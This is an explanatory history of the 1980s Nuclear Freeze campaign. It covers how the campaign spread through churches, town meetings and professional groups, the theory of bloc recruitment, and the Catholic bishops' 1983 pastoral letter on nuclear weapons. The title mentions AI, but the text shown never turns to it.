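# How the 1980s Nuclear Freeze campaign enlisted churches, town meetings and professional groups, and what an AI equivalent would need

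## The freeze proposal and the campaign behind it

The Nuclear Freeze was an American campaign of the early 1980s that asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals, with both countries stopping at the same time and under verification. It began in 1980 among a few small peace organizations. Within three years it had helped bring close to a million people to a rally in New York and had won passage of a resolution in the House of Representatives, though the two governments never negotiated the agreement it wanted. Much of its growth came through existing institutions formed for other purposes, including churches, synagogues, town meetings, medical associations and unions. People who now want to slow or limit the development of the most capable AI systems have reason to study how the campaign spread this way, because they may need the support of similar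 institutions.

### What the Call asked for

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the founding document, came to the subject by accident. In 1968, while living in Stockholm, she took a temporary job as a typist at a new peace research institute. The reports she typed astonished her, as she recalls in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*. By 1979 she was working on a doctorate in arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That December she told a convention of about 600 activists that the peace movement was confusing people with a jumble of demands, some tiny and some utopian. She thought they could build a national movement if every group backed one demand of moderate size that bound the Soviets as well as the Americans. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that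 the main groups behind the convention already favored an American moratorium on nuclear weapons, so Forsberg's change was to make it bilateral.

Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" appeared in April 1980 as a four-page statement. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union for "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", and of the missiles and new aircraft meant mainly to deliver them, according to the core text reprinted in the magazine Southern Exposure. The freeze was a first step, with reductions to follow. Forsberg's institute published the Call jointly with three religious peace groups: the American Friends Service Committee (a Quaker body), Clergy and Laity Concerned, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation. The text closed by urging readers to take it to their town councils, garden groups, Kiwanis Clubs and school boards, so winning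 over existing organizations was part of the plan from the first printing.

The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter in a study of arms control, notes that nobody ever issued an authoritative text of the proposal, and reconstructs Forsberg's fuller version from the Call and a later article. Both countries would stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons, stop testing and assembling warheads, and stop testing, building and fielding missiles. They could maintain and replace existing weapons until negotiated cuts removed them. The ban did not cover submarines. Aircraft that could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs were harder to deal with, and Forsberg offered several options, including leaving the planes out and controlling only their warheads. The abstract of her *Scientific American* article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, insists on a complete halt partly because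 it would be easier to verify. A single new missile would show that a total ban had been broken, without the full count needed to check a ceiling.

Both countries relied on deterrence, which means preventing attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation, and both could already retaliate many times over. Forsberg worried about the coming generation of "counterforce" weapons, built to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they could be used. Such weapons give an advantage to whoever fires first, and they give a frightened government a reason to launch on warning alone. She argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, and that halting both at that point would be safer than letting both modernize.

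### Why it was easier to explain than SALT II

The arms-control proposal being debated in 1979 was SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty that set ceilings on long-range nuclear forces. Forsberg thought it weak because it eliminated no new weapons and in effect legalized the next generation of them. The Senate was already resisting the treaty when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and in January 1980 President Carter withdrew it from consideration. Forsberg concluded that if such a modest treaty could run into that much trouble, arms control needed a public movement behind it.

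Randy Kehler came to the freeze as a local organizer at a peace center in western Massachusetts. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randy Kehler, 1987* (1987), he says activists were torn over SALT II. They hated to oppose a treaty that made some progress, but feared that supporting it would fool people into thinking it had made more. Then he heard of an amendment from Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, that called for a complete halt on both sides. Kehler wanted an idea he could explain to a neighbor, and this one was simple enough because both countries would stop and then negotiate reductions. He had no weapons numbers or timetables to explain, and the bilateral wording answered the obvious objection about disarming alone. When he and others put the question on local ballots in November 1980, 59 of 62 towns approved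 it, including many that voted for Ronald Reagan.

The proposal's simplicity drew criticism from specialists. Some supporters of SALT objected that a comprehensive freeze would take years to negotiate, distract from a treaty already signed, and leave existing instabilities in place. Others shared those doubts but endorsed the freeze to push the administration back to the negotiating table. Reagan argued that the Soviets had a "definite margin of superiority" which a freeze would lock in. In 1964, Moscow had rejected Washington's proposal for a partial freeze by arguing that it would lock in an American advantage. Whether the freeze was prudent therefore depended a good deal on whether the arsenals were equal, which most voters had no means of judging.

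### The setting

Many people joined the freeze campaign because they feared nuclear war. David Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, cites a September 1981 Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans called nuclear war a real possibility and 30 percent rated the chances "good" or "certain". The Soviet Union was fielding new medium-range missiles against Western Europe, and NATO planned to answer with American cruise and Pershing II missiles. Huge marches against these weapons filled European capitals that autumn and made American front pages. In Washington, the new administration was buying weapons on a large scale and talking about using them. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told members of Congress that the United States might fire a nuclear weapon "for demonstrative purposes" in a European war. Other officials told cities to plan for mass evacuation, and Forsberg remembered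 one reassurance that people with enough shovels could dig in and survive.

The two founders disagreed about how much Reagan contributed to the movement's rise. Kehler liked the quip that the campaign doubled in size every time the president opened his mouth. Forsberg insisted that the movement would have come even if Carter had won. The dates partly support both views. The Call appeared seven months before Reagan's election, but Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* notes that it drew little attention at the time. The campaign's rapid growth came in early 1982, after a year of such remarks from Reagan.

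### A small office and a large number of groups

Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa drew up a plan covering 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over the peace organizations, then the major interest groups, then "Middle America" through public education, and only then enter electoral politics. A conference at Georgetown University in March 1981 founded a national organization, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. Cortright describes it as a loose coordinating body with limited staff, an annual conference and a national committee of state and local organizers.

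The freeze campaign's leaders wanted to appear mainstream, so they turned down office space from East Coast peace groups and set up in St. Louis. Kehler, its first paid employee, had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, but Wittner portrays him as a clean-cut consensus builder who wanted a moderate course. Kehler recalled a first-year budget of about $40,000, most of it from a few wealthy people around Boston and New York.

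An office of that size could not have created all the local groups that followed. Kehler remembered sending a list of them to the printer and hearing from 15, 20 or even 100 more before it went out. Donors phoned to ask whom to make the check out to and declined his offer of a proposal. Southern Exposure reported in 1982 that most freeze groups in Tennessee had grown out of existing groups, including a chapter of the Christian hunger organization Bread for the World. Local groups also changed the message. Freeze activists in Memphis joined with a public housing tenants' organization and used a petition demanding that the money saved go to human needs. Some members feared that this would put off people who favored both disarmament and cuts in social programs.

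The national press missed nearly all of this until early 1982, when many Vermont town meetings voted for the freeze and Senators Edward Kennedy and Hatfield offered to sponsor it in Congress. The offer came much earlier than Kehler and Forsberg had planned, because they wanted several years of local organizing before any fight in Washington. They were torn, but neither saw how they could turn down two senators.

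### From Central Park to the 1984 election

The main events then came quickly:

- March 10, 1982: Kennedy and Hatfield introduce the freeze resolution in the Senate, and Representatives Edward Markey and Silvio Conte introduce it in the House.
- June 12, 1982: Between 750,000 and a million people rally in New York's Central Park for disarmament, with the freeze as the leading demand.
- August 5, 1982: The House replaces the freeze text with a substitute by 204 votes to 202, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982).
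- March 1983: Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to build defenses against ballistic missiles.
- May 4, 1983: The House passes an amended freeze resolution by 278 to 149, the count in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983).
- May 24, 1983: The House approves money for the MX, a new long-range missile, by 239 to 186, as Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123* (1983) shows. The Senate follows the next day by 59 to 39, in Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 114* (1983).
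- October 31, 1983: The Senate sets a freeze amendment aside by 58 to 40.
- November 1984: Reagan wins re-election over Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze.

The freeze lost narrowly in August 1982, though participants later misremembered the vote (Kehler recalled losing by one vote, Forsberg a tie that two Republicans broke). Reagan had lobbied members personally, and in his diary for that day he credited his phone calls (Reagan Foundation, 1982). The substitute gave members a comfortable alternative by backing the administration's new arms talks, known as START, and calling for equal and sharply lower force levels, with any freeze to come after the reductions. Because Reagan was proposing in those talks to cut ballistic missile warheads by at least a third (Congressional Research Service, 1982), he could attack the freeze for asking too little.

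Freeze supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 House seats in the November elections, but by the following May opponents had amended the resolution. One amendment would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Another provided that the resolution would not prevent the United States from modernizing and deploying weapons before both countries had ratified an agreement. The resolution was also non-binding, but Reagan still rejected it as "not an answer to arms control that I can responsibly support" (Reagan Library, 1983).

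The House then backed the MX missile. Forsberg said the vote "tore up the freeze movement", because the MX was just the kind of counterforce weapon the campaign existed to stop. The vote totals imply that at least 80 or so members supported both the freeze resolution and the MX. This was not strictly a contradiction, since the amended resolution allowed new weapons in the meantime. Kehler came to think that few members had ever believed in a freeze, guessing fewer than a hundred and perhaps fifty. He thought the rest had voted for it because it pleased their constituents and carried no political risk. In December 1983 the campaign decided to press for a cutoff of funds for testing and deploying weapons, which was riskier for members to support, and its backing in Congress shrank.

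The Strategic Defense Initiative competed with the freeze for public support. It offered to protect Americans from nuclear missiles, whereas deterrence could only threaten retaliation. Kehler thought Reagan's speech announcing the program was laughable. A year later, at the Republican platform hearings in Dallas, he watched a promotional film for it that called deterrence morally bankrupt and the arms race a road to destruction. For most of the film, he thought someone had loaded one from his own side by mistake. Forsberg was convinced that Reagan launched the program to stop the freeze, but she was a participant inferring his motive from the timing. Both pointed out that missile defense had no grassroots groups behind it at first, although it had majorities in the polls, some nearly as large as the freeze's. Kehler concluded that people's answers to pollsters are a poor guide to what they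 will act on.

In 1984 the Democratic platform promised a set of temporary moratoria leading to a full freeze, while Reagan softened his language and spoke of negotiation. Henry Richard Maar, whose history of the movement Cortright reviews, thinks Reagan's re-election did the movement "irreparable damage". Cortright thinks this is overstated, because other disarmament groups kept growing and Congress later cut off money for nuclear tests. The campaign lasted until 1987, when it merged with SANE, an older disarmament group.

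### Counting the endorsements

Published counts of the bodies that endorsed the freeze differ, partly because they come from different dates and partly because there was no agreed definition of an endorsement. Southern Exposure's figures cover "some form of the freeze resolution". Wittner includes legislatures where only one chamber voted yes, and he takes his local totals from a document by the campaign, which had reason to count generously. He also lists the Roman Catholic Church as a supporter, although Cortright notes that the American bishops never endorsed the freeze by name. Cortright's count of cities is far lower than the others and is undated. The number of national organizations is the least certain. Wittner reports hundreds, many of them new to defense issues, and names the American Nurses Association, the National Education Association and the U.S. Conference of Mayors among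 them.

| Type of body | Endorsements | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| City councils | 276 | September 1982 | Southern Exposure |
| City councils | More than 370 | November 1983 | Wittner |
| Cities, by voters or lawmakers | 29 | Undated | Cortright |
| Town meetings | 446 | September 1982 | Southern Exposure |
| Town meetings | 800 | Undated | Cortright |
| County councils | 56 | September 1982 | Southern Exposure |
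| County councils | 71 | November 1983 | Wittner |
| State legislatures | 17 | September 1982 | Southern Exposure |
| State legislatures, one or both houses | 23 | November 1983 | Wittner |
| State legislatures | 17 | Undated | Cortright |
| National organizations | "Hundreds" | Undated | Wittner |
| National labor unions | 25, plus the AFL-CIO federation | By February 1985 | Wittner |

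## Recruiting whole organizations instead of individuals

A count of endorsements shows which organizations voted for the freeze, but very little about how many of their members worked for it. Sociologists had already explained why a campaign might recruit organizations anyway. Bloc recruitment, an idea from Anthony Oberschall's *Social Conflict and Social Movements* (1973), means bringing people into a movement by winning over groups they already belong to, instead of recruiting them one by one. König (1999), in *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, describes it as existing voluntary associations merging into a movement. An organizer looks for the leaders of groups whose aims are close to her own, and if she convinces a leader, part of the membership usually follows.

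### Why a group is easier to recruit than a crowd

Oberschall argued that the people who join protest movements mostly belong to organized groups already, because members of such groups have leaders, ways of reaching one another and some practice at acting together. He rejected an older view that movements pick up lonely and uprooted people who have no community to hold them back.

Belonging to a group also helps with the free-rider problem. If the superpowers had stopped building missiles, everyone in a town would have been safer, including those who had stayed at home. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people who see they will benefit either way will leave the work to others unless they get some personal reward for doing it. A new movement has few such rewards to offer, but McAdam, McCarthy and Zald point out in *Social Movements*, a 1988 survey of the field, that an established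 group already provides them: friendship, standing, and the knowledge that others will notice an absence. If an organizer can get a congregation to treat peace work as part of membership, those rewards will apply to that work too. People who talk a problem over in a group are also more likely to conclude that it has a political cause than people who worry about it alone.

Oberschall believed that isolation from the rest of society helped a group mobilize, because officials and employers had fewer loyalties to appeal to and fewer reprisals to threaten. McAdam and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the success of southern Blacks and farmworkers. By contrast, the congregations, town meetings and medical associations that hosted the freeze campaign had ties throughout American society, and many of their members had reputations to protect. Such groups would probably prefer a moderate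 demand, which the freeze offered.

### Friends, coalitions and endorsements

Bloc recruitment overlaps with recruitment through friends. In 1980 David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson reviewed nine studies of how people joined movements. McAdam and colleagues report that in all but one, earlier personal contact with a member was the largest source of recruits. In Snow's study of 330 American members of a Buddhist movement, 82 percent had joined through someone they knew.

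But recruiting through friends has limits. Waging Nonviolence's *get beyond your friends* (2013), an article for organizers, describes a campus group campaigning against a tuition increase that nearly every student dislikes. The group grows for a while and then stops, because its members have asked everyone in their own social circle and few outsiders join on their own. An organizer who wins over an existing club reaches another social circle all at once.

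The kind of tie seems to matter too. According to *Soc 924*, an annotated reading list on networks and movements from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a 2008 study by Chaeyoon Lim found little evidence that close friends recruit activists better than acquaintances do. It did find that ties formed in civic associations worked better than other ties at bringing people to protests. That is encouraging for anyone planning to work through churches and clubs, where most members are only acquaintances.

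In a coalition, organizations agree on a shared aim and divide the work while keeping their separate identities. Their leaders can arrange this without asking members for anything. An endorsement requires even less, since a board or convention only has to pass a resolution. Either may lead to bloc recruitment, but that happens only when members of the group start taking part.

### Mobilizing structures and the four levels of support

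Mobilizing structures are the organizations and informal networks that a movement uses to recruit people and get them to act. The freeze campaign's office in St. Louis was one, and so was any parish whose members collected signatures after Mass. Some are very informal. The sit-in movement of 1960 began with four students in Greensboro, North Carolina, who had discussed the idea in their dormitory rooms.

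Because organizations can support a cause in very different ways, it is useful to separate four levels of support:

- **Endorse.** The organization puts its name to the proposal.
- **Lend resources.** It provides things like a meeting room, its mailing list, money or the time of its staff.
- **Run its own program.** It teaches or campaigns on the issue under its own name and in its own language, for instance through a lecture series or a set of sermons.
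- **Bring its members to act.** It asks them to petition, lobby, march or vote, and enough of them do so to matter.

Each level on the list requires more of an organization than the one before, though organizations don't always go through them in order. A church can lend its basement to a freeze group without voting on the freeze. The Catholic bishops never endorsed the freeze by name but still put years of work into their own teaching on nuclear weapons. Most of the town meetings and councils in the published tallies are there because of a vote, which is the first level. Bloc recruitment in Oberschall's sense happens only at the fourth level.

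### Churches in two other movements

The civil rights movement is the standard American example. In *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), which draws on archives and interviews with participants, Aldon Morris attributes the movement's rapid spread mainly to the strength and breadth of existing Black organizations. Churches supplied leaders, money, meeting halls and a weekly audience. In Montgomery, Alabama, ministers announced the 1955 bus boycott from their pulpits on the Sunday before it started, so much of the city's Black population heard about it within a few hours from people they trusted. Because Morris concentrated on places where a movement arose, his evidence shows more about what an active church could contribute than about how often churches became active.

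In a 1987 essay, John McCarthy compared the two sides of the abortion conflict. The pro-life movement could work through churches, particularly Catholic parishes. Supporters of legal abortion were numerous but had no comparable local groups, which he called an "infrastructure deficit", and their organizations relied on direct mail and paid staff instead. The comparison is useful because both movements faced the same courts and legislatures in the same years. But opponents of abortion may also have felt more strongly about it, which could explain some of the difference in activity.

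Religious groups were an obvious place to look for this kind of support in the United States, where they were the most common form of associational membership. A congregation's hall and telephone list are equally useful to any cause its members will accept. McAdam and colleagues list abolition, prohibition, civil rights and the second Ku Klux Klan among the movements with organizational roots in churches.

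Ties to a group can also keep people out of a movement. König argues that lower-middle-class Americans with close family ties were less likely to join movements such as New Age groups, which drew on people without such ties. Recruiting organizations may also bring conflict into a movement. Students for a Democratic Society, the main radical student organization of the 1960s, attracted members of the Progressive Labor Party, and its national leaders suspected them of joining to recruit for their own party. König, following other research, attributes the student group's destruction to that conflict.

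### The Dutch demonstration of 1983

Scholars agree that personal networks are key to understanding who takes part in protests, according to Walgrave and Wouters (2014) in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*. But a study that covers only participants cannot count the people who received the same request and stayed home. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017) notes that researchers seldom compare the two groups because it is hard to interview people both before and after the event.

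Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a demonstration very close to the freeze in subject and date. In October 1983 about 550,000 people gathered in The Hague to oppose the stationing of new American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. The researchers interviewed 114 people before and after the demonstration and distinguished four reasons for staying away: people did not sympathize with the movement, no one had tried to mobilize them, they did not want to go, or they wanted to go but something prevented them.

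Sympathy and publicity were not enough to get most people to the demonstration. About 26 percent of the sample rejected its goals, leaving roughly three-quarters as possible recruits. Around three-fifths of the sample sympathized and had been reached by some appeal, but only about one in ten intended to go, and 4 percent went. The largest loss by far, about half of everyone interviewed, came between hearing the appeal and deciding to go.

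Four percent of 114 is only about five people, too few to estimate precisely how often intentions turned into attendance. The overall figure is still plausible, because 550,000 people was just under 4 percent of the Dutch population at the time.

According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison list, network ties were the strongest predictor both of hearing about the event and of deciding to go. The effect on deciding matters more to an organizer, given the stage at which people dropped out. The same two researchers later studied a Dutch peace petition and found that the best-connected sympathizers were the least likely to lose interest or never get round to signing.

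### A worked example

A small calculation shows where the advantage of bloc recruitment comes from, and how easily it can disappear. Every number in it is invented.

In a hypothetical comparison, one organizer writes to 1,500 individuals about a rally, and another wins the endorsement of 40 congregations with 200 members each. If 20 of those congregations do nothing after the vote, and an appeal from the pulpit or a fellow member reaches half the members of the other 20, the second organizer reaches 2,000 people. The comparison assumes that people respond at the same rate to a letter and to an appeal in church.

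| Step | Letters | Congregations |
|---|---|---|
| People in principle within reach | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| Members of congregations that do more than vote (half) | n/a | 4,000 |
| Read the letter (40%) or hear the appeal (50%) | 600 | 2,000 |
| Say they will come (10%) | 60 | 200 |
| Come (half of those) | 30 | 100 |

The second organizer gets more than three times as many people to the rally, entirely because she reached more people. If people were also twice as likely to say yes when a fellow member asked, she would get 200.

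Her result depends heavily on how many of the forty congregations act after the vote. Each one that does sends five people. If only six act, she gets 30 people, the same as her colleague with the letters, and if only four do, she gets 20. She could still report 40 endorsements in every case.

Her time counts as well. Suppose each letter takes five minutes, or 125 hours for the whole mailing. Suppose also that she had to visit 80 congregations to win over 40, at three hours a visit, or 240 hours in all. To match the letters hour for hour, she needs about twelve active congregations. But the visits are useful beyond a single rally, because next month she can telephone the same twenty ministers, while the other organizer has to start on another 1,500 envelopes.

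### Do organizations lead or follow?

The organizations may not have caused the freeze to grow, since boards and councils like to join things that are already succeeding. The main tallies of freeze endorsements date from September 1982 and November 1983, after the movement had become national news, so many of the groups listed may have been following public opinion. The earliest hosts are a better test because they were involved before the publicity. But three of them, the groups that published the Call with Forsberg's institute in 1980, were already peace organizations, so their support is weak evidence of what an ordinary parish or medical society could do.

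Events may also have mobilized individuals and organizations at the same time. McAdam and colleagues describe protest rising after shocks such as the Santa Barbara oil spill and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Officials' talk of using shovels to survive a nuclear war could have frightened a minister and his congregation in the same week, so neither would have needed to recruit the other.

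In the civil rights case, the timing fits the claim that existing organizations helped produce the mass protests, because Black churches and colleges had been growing for decades beforehand. But the migration to cities that filled the churches also freed people from the planters' control, and the growing Black vote gave protesters more bargaining power in Washington. Either change could have encouraged protest without much help from the churches.

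The best evidence on cause and effect concerns individuals. In 1964 the Freedom Summer project sent volunteers to Mississippi to work for civil rights, and Doug McAdam later coded 1,068 of the applications. Applicants who withdrew supported the project's aims as strongly as those who went, but those who went had about twice as many strong ties to other volunteers and belonged to more organizations. The ties existed before the summer began, so the project cannot have created them. This supports the claim that, among people with similar opinions, membership draws people into action. It doesn't show whether an organization's decision to join has the same effect. To find out, a researcher would have to compare similar towns with and without active congregations.

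### Agreement without much action

Even if organizations do bring people in, a cause that every organization can accept might be one that nobody will take risks for. Two essays in the same 1992 volume disagreed about this.

John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson used the term "consensus movements" for movements whose goals have wide support in a community and little or no organized opposition. Their main example was the campaign against drunk driving. Because no one organized to defend drunk driving, schools, churches and police departments could help without offending anyone, and the movement grew quickly by using resources that civic groups and the state already had. Consensus makes the first two of the four levels easy to reach.

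Michael Schwartz and Shuva Paul replied that consensus movements "cannot be instruments of social change", as their subtitle put it. They distinguished mobilizing resources from mobilizing people. A movement with no opponents can collect money and official goodwill, but it gives its supporters little reason to make sacrifices together and is badly prepared when someone powerful resists.

Consensus is enough to achieve some goals. *A Tale of Two Bike Lanes* applies the term to a Denver community organization that used crowdfunding to help pay for a protected bike lane. The group wanted one specific project and worked with the public authorities whose cooperation it needed to build it. The freeze campaign, by contrast, wanted two governments to give up weapons programs that both considered essential.

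The freeze was a consensus movement in much of small-town America, where it met so little resistance that people could vote for it and for Reagan on the same day. In Washington it was a conflict, and the president telephoned members of Congress to defeat it. Schwartz and Paul's argument fits Washington well. Many members of the House voted for a non-binding freeze and then for the MX missile, and support in Congress shrank once the campaign asked for a cutoff of funds. The argument explains the Central Park rally less well, because a demand chosen for its broad appeal drew at least 750,000 people. But a rally takes a single day, and the members of Congress who voted for the MX were betting that few of those people would still be pressing them at the next election.

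## The Catholic bishops' pastoral letter of 1983

The Roman Catholic Church was the largest religious body that freeze supporters could hope to win over, with about 51 million American members and a hierarchy that could speak to all of them. On May 3, 1983, its bishops adopted a pastoral letter, a formal teaching document addressed to their church, on nuclear weapons. They condemned most of the ways a nuclear war might be fought and called for a halt to new nuclear weapons in words very close to Forsberg's. If bloc recruitment works by convincing leaders first, it should have worked here, but convincing the bishops turned out to be easier than recruiting their members.

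### The committee and its hearings

American bishops had seldom opposed their government's wars. *Bishops and the Bomb*, Ostling's November 1982 report in Time, calls their earlier support for American foreign policy almost jingoistic and gives several reasons for the change. The Second Vatican Council, the church's reforming assembly of the 1960s, had told Catholics to work for social justice and had condemned the destruction of whole cities. The bishops turned against the Vietnam War only in 1971, and one Vatican official thought they were now making up for having spoken so late. The Supreme Court's 1973 abortion decision drew them into political campaigning, and many came to see nuclear war as another question about killing the innocent. Reagan's campaign speeches also alarmed them. In November 1980, the month of his election, they authorized a committee to write a letter on war and peace.

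Archbishop John Roach, the president of the bishops' conference, deliberately picked five bishops who disagreed for the drafting committee. The chairman was Joseph Bernardin, later archbishop of Chicago, who had a gift for compromise. John O'Connor ran the church's ministry to the armed forces. Thomas Gumbleton, an auxiliary bishop in Detroit, headed Pax Christi USA, a Catholic peace organization with strong pacifist leanings. Daniel Reilly and George Fulcher were moderates.

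Gumbleton helped found Pax Christi USA in 1972, according to *Bishops wrestled with possibility of nuclear annihilation in pastoral letter* (Pattison, 2022). *Bishop Thomas Gumbleton and Pax Christi USA's Contribution* (Fahey, 2022) traces the group's part in the letter back through a Disarmament Commission and a series of bishops' Masses for Peace. By late 1982 the group had 57 bishops as members, equal to about a fifth of the number who attended that November's national meeting. This bloc recruitment among the leaders themselves is better evidence for the method than the three religious peace groups that published the Call, because the hierarchy was not already a peace organization. However, some of the 57 may have joined only as public alarm grew.

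The committee started work in July 1981 and held 14 hearings. Its 36 witnesses included Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, his predecessor Harold Brown, the SALT negotiator Gerard Smith, theologians, biblical scholars, physicians and peace protesters. Bruce Russett, a political scientist at Yale, was the principal consultant. Probably few other groups that supported a halt consulted so widely first.

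### Three drafts and one disputed verb

The bishops circulated three drafts, in June 1982, November 1982 and the spring of 1983, and argued about them in public. The text grew from 66 pages to about 150 (Hansen 2013).

When news of the first draft leaked, William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote to fellow Catholics asking them to press the administration's views on the bishops. Weinberger sent Bernardin a statement in September. In October Vernon Walters, a retired general who worked for the State Department, went to Rome to brief the pope. Ostling judged that the effort changed nobody's mind.

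The second draft appeared shortly before the November elections. It recommended agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new strategic weapons, which Christianity Today (1982), an evangelical magazine, described as "in essence, a nuclear freeze." The bishops debated it in Washington in front of television cameras. During the meeting, Clark sent them a seven-page letter complaining that they had misread American policy and ignored the reductions the administration was already proposing to Moscow.

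Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans wanted to scrap the draft because he thought it overlooked the suffering of people under communism. Archbishop Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle wanted the United States to disarm unilaterally and was withholding half his income tax to protest military spending. Yet only four bishops voted against a special meeting in Chicago the following May to finish the letter.

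The Vatican intervened in January 1983 by calling Bernardin and Roach to Rome to meet European bishops. *The Bishops Stay the Course*, Cort's sympathetic account in the left-wing magazine Dissent, reports that Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger opened the meeting by denying that a national bishops' conference had a mandate to teach. A Vatican official's summary then urged the Americans to avoid technical and political questions. The pope's own recommendations were easier to satisfy. He wanted the letter to separate official church teaching from its practical application, and to point out that the Soviet Union did not accept the church's moral authority.

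The third draft, released in April, changed "halt" to "curb." Cort attributes the change to outside pressure and to O'Connor's objections, which led the other four committee members to panic slightly. The change mattered because a government can curb an arms race by lowering a ceiling or slowing a production line. The new wording therefore fitted Reagan's arms proposals about as well as it fitted the freeze, and his officials were delighted.

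A few days before the Chicago meeting, the committee voted to restore "halt," and on May 2 the full body of bishops backed it with almost no opposition. Christianity Today's report on the final vote credits the reversal to the Chicago meeting. The two accounts are compatible if the committee had realized what the other bishops wanted and acted first.

The bishops then went further than their committee, which had called starting a nuclear war "an unjustifiable moral risk." Archbishop John Quinn of San Francisco proposed saying instead that the bishops could perceive no situation that would justify it, and they agreed. O'Connor and Hannan proposed at least 13 amendments to soften the text, but all failed or were withdrawn. The bishops approved the letter on May 3 by a vote of 238 to 9.

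The House passed its amended freeze resolution the next day. Cort writes that it followed the bishops' advice, but the timing is weak evidence of that. If the bishops influenced members, they probably did so through the second draft, which had been public for six months.

The administration did get two revisions, according to Christianity Today, in which the bishops acknowledged its interest in arms control and its stated opposition to targeting civilians. They worded the first acknowledgment cautiously, writing that the American proposals in Geneva "are said to be designed to achieve deep cuts."

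### The moral argument

The bishops reasoned from just war theory, a set of tests that Christian thinkers have developed since Augustine. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) starts from a presumption against war. To override it, a government needs a just cause, proper authority, right intention, a reasonable chance of success, and no peaceful alternative left. The good it expects must be in proportion to the damage. The government must also accept that its cause is never absolutely just, which limits what it may do to pursue that cause.

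Even a justified war must stay within two limits. Discrimination forbids direct attacks on noncombatants, among whom the bishops count schoolchildren, hospital patients, farmers and most factory workers. Proportionality forbids an attack whose harm outweighs the good it achieves, even if nobody intended the harm. Bombing a barracks in the middle of a city might satisfy discrimination but still violate proportionality.

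The bishops ruled out nuclear attacks on population centers under all circumstances, including retaliation after an enemy had destroyed American cities. This judgment followed from the just-war principle of discrimination and required no military expertise. They wrote that no Christian could rightfully carry out an order to kill noncombatants deliberately.

NATO kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. The principle of discrimination between soldiers and civilians could not alone rule this out, because a commander might aim a small weapon at a column of tanks. The bishops opposed starting a nuclear exchange because expert witnesses had told them that commanders in battle probably could not keep it under control, and they judged the danger of escalation too great. They urged NATO to move rapidly toward a policy of no first use while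 it built up an adequate non-nuclear defense, and conceded that this would take time.

The remaining case was limited nuclear war, in which a country answers a nuclear attack by striking only military targets. The bishops did not ban this, but they asked whether leaders would know what was happening, whether anyone could rule out computer errors, and whether casualties would still run into the millions. They said they were "highly skeptical" and placed the burden of proof on anyone who thought such a war could stay limited.

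Catholic teaching condemns intending an evil act as well as committing one, so a threat to destroy cities is wrong even if nobody carries it out. The bishops had already said this in 1976. But in June 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could be morally acceptable as a step toward disarmament. The bishops then had to decide whether American deterrence met that standard.

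Clark had assured Bernardin in January 1983 that the United States did not target the Soviet civilian population "as such." The bishops accepted this as an answer in principle to the question of discrimination, but they were more troubled by proportionality. They had learned that American war plans identified 60 military targets within Moscow and 40,000 in the Soviet Union as a whole. Officials admitted to them that the deaths in a substantial exchange would be almost indistinguishable from those in a deliberate attack on cities.

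The bishops ended by giving deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance." A country could keep nuclear weapons only to prevent others from using theirs, and it had to settle for enough to do that rather than seek superiority. It also had to judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely. The bishops therefore opposed weapons that were themselves vulnerable to attack and could also quickly destroy the other side's missiles. They added in a note that several experts put the MX and the Pershing II in this class.

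If a deterrent needs only to be sufficient, and both arsenals are already more than sufficient, neither country has a good reason to add to its own. The bishops therefore recommended that the two countries immediately agree, with verification, "to halt the testing, production, and deployment of new nuclear weapons systems." They also asked for deep cuts, a complete ban on nuclear tests and the removal of short-range weapons.

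The letter's argument is weakest on deterrence. William O'Brien, a political scientist at Georgetown, objected that a threat deters only if the country making it credibly intends to carry it out. The Catholic writer Michael Novak thought a country must be willing to use nuclear weapons in order to avoid using them. The first draft answered this by allowing retaliation against military targets, but the committee dropped that passage because it no longer believed such a war could be contained. Bernardin admitted to reporters in November 1982 that the text had become ambiguous about whether any use of nuclear weapons could be moral.

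The final version of the letter does not fully resolve whether any use of nuclear weapons is permissible. The bishops prohibited attacks on cities and first use, but only expressed doubt about other uses. This leaves open a narrow possibility of retaliation against isolated military targets, and their acceptance of deterrence has to rest on that possibility.

Pacifist bishops also objected to the letter's conditional acceptance of deterrence. They pointed out that decades of deterrence had produced no real disarmament, and they feared that others would quote the letter to support a buildup. The majority respectfully recorded this view but declined to adopt it.

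### In what sense the bishops endorsed the freeze

The bishops claimed different levels of authority for different parts of the letter. Some statements were universally binding moral principles, such as the immunity of noncombatants. Others repeated the teaching of popes and the Second Vatican Council. When the bishops applied principles to particular policies, they made prudential judgments, which depend on facts that can change and that people of good will may read differently. They gave their opposition to the first use of nuclear weapons as an example. Catholics had to take these judgments seriously but were not bound in conscience to accept them.

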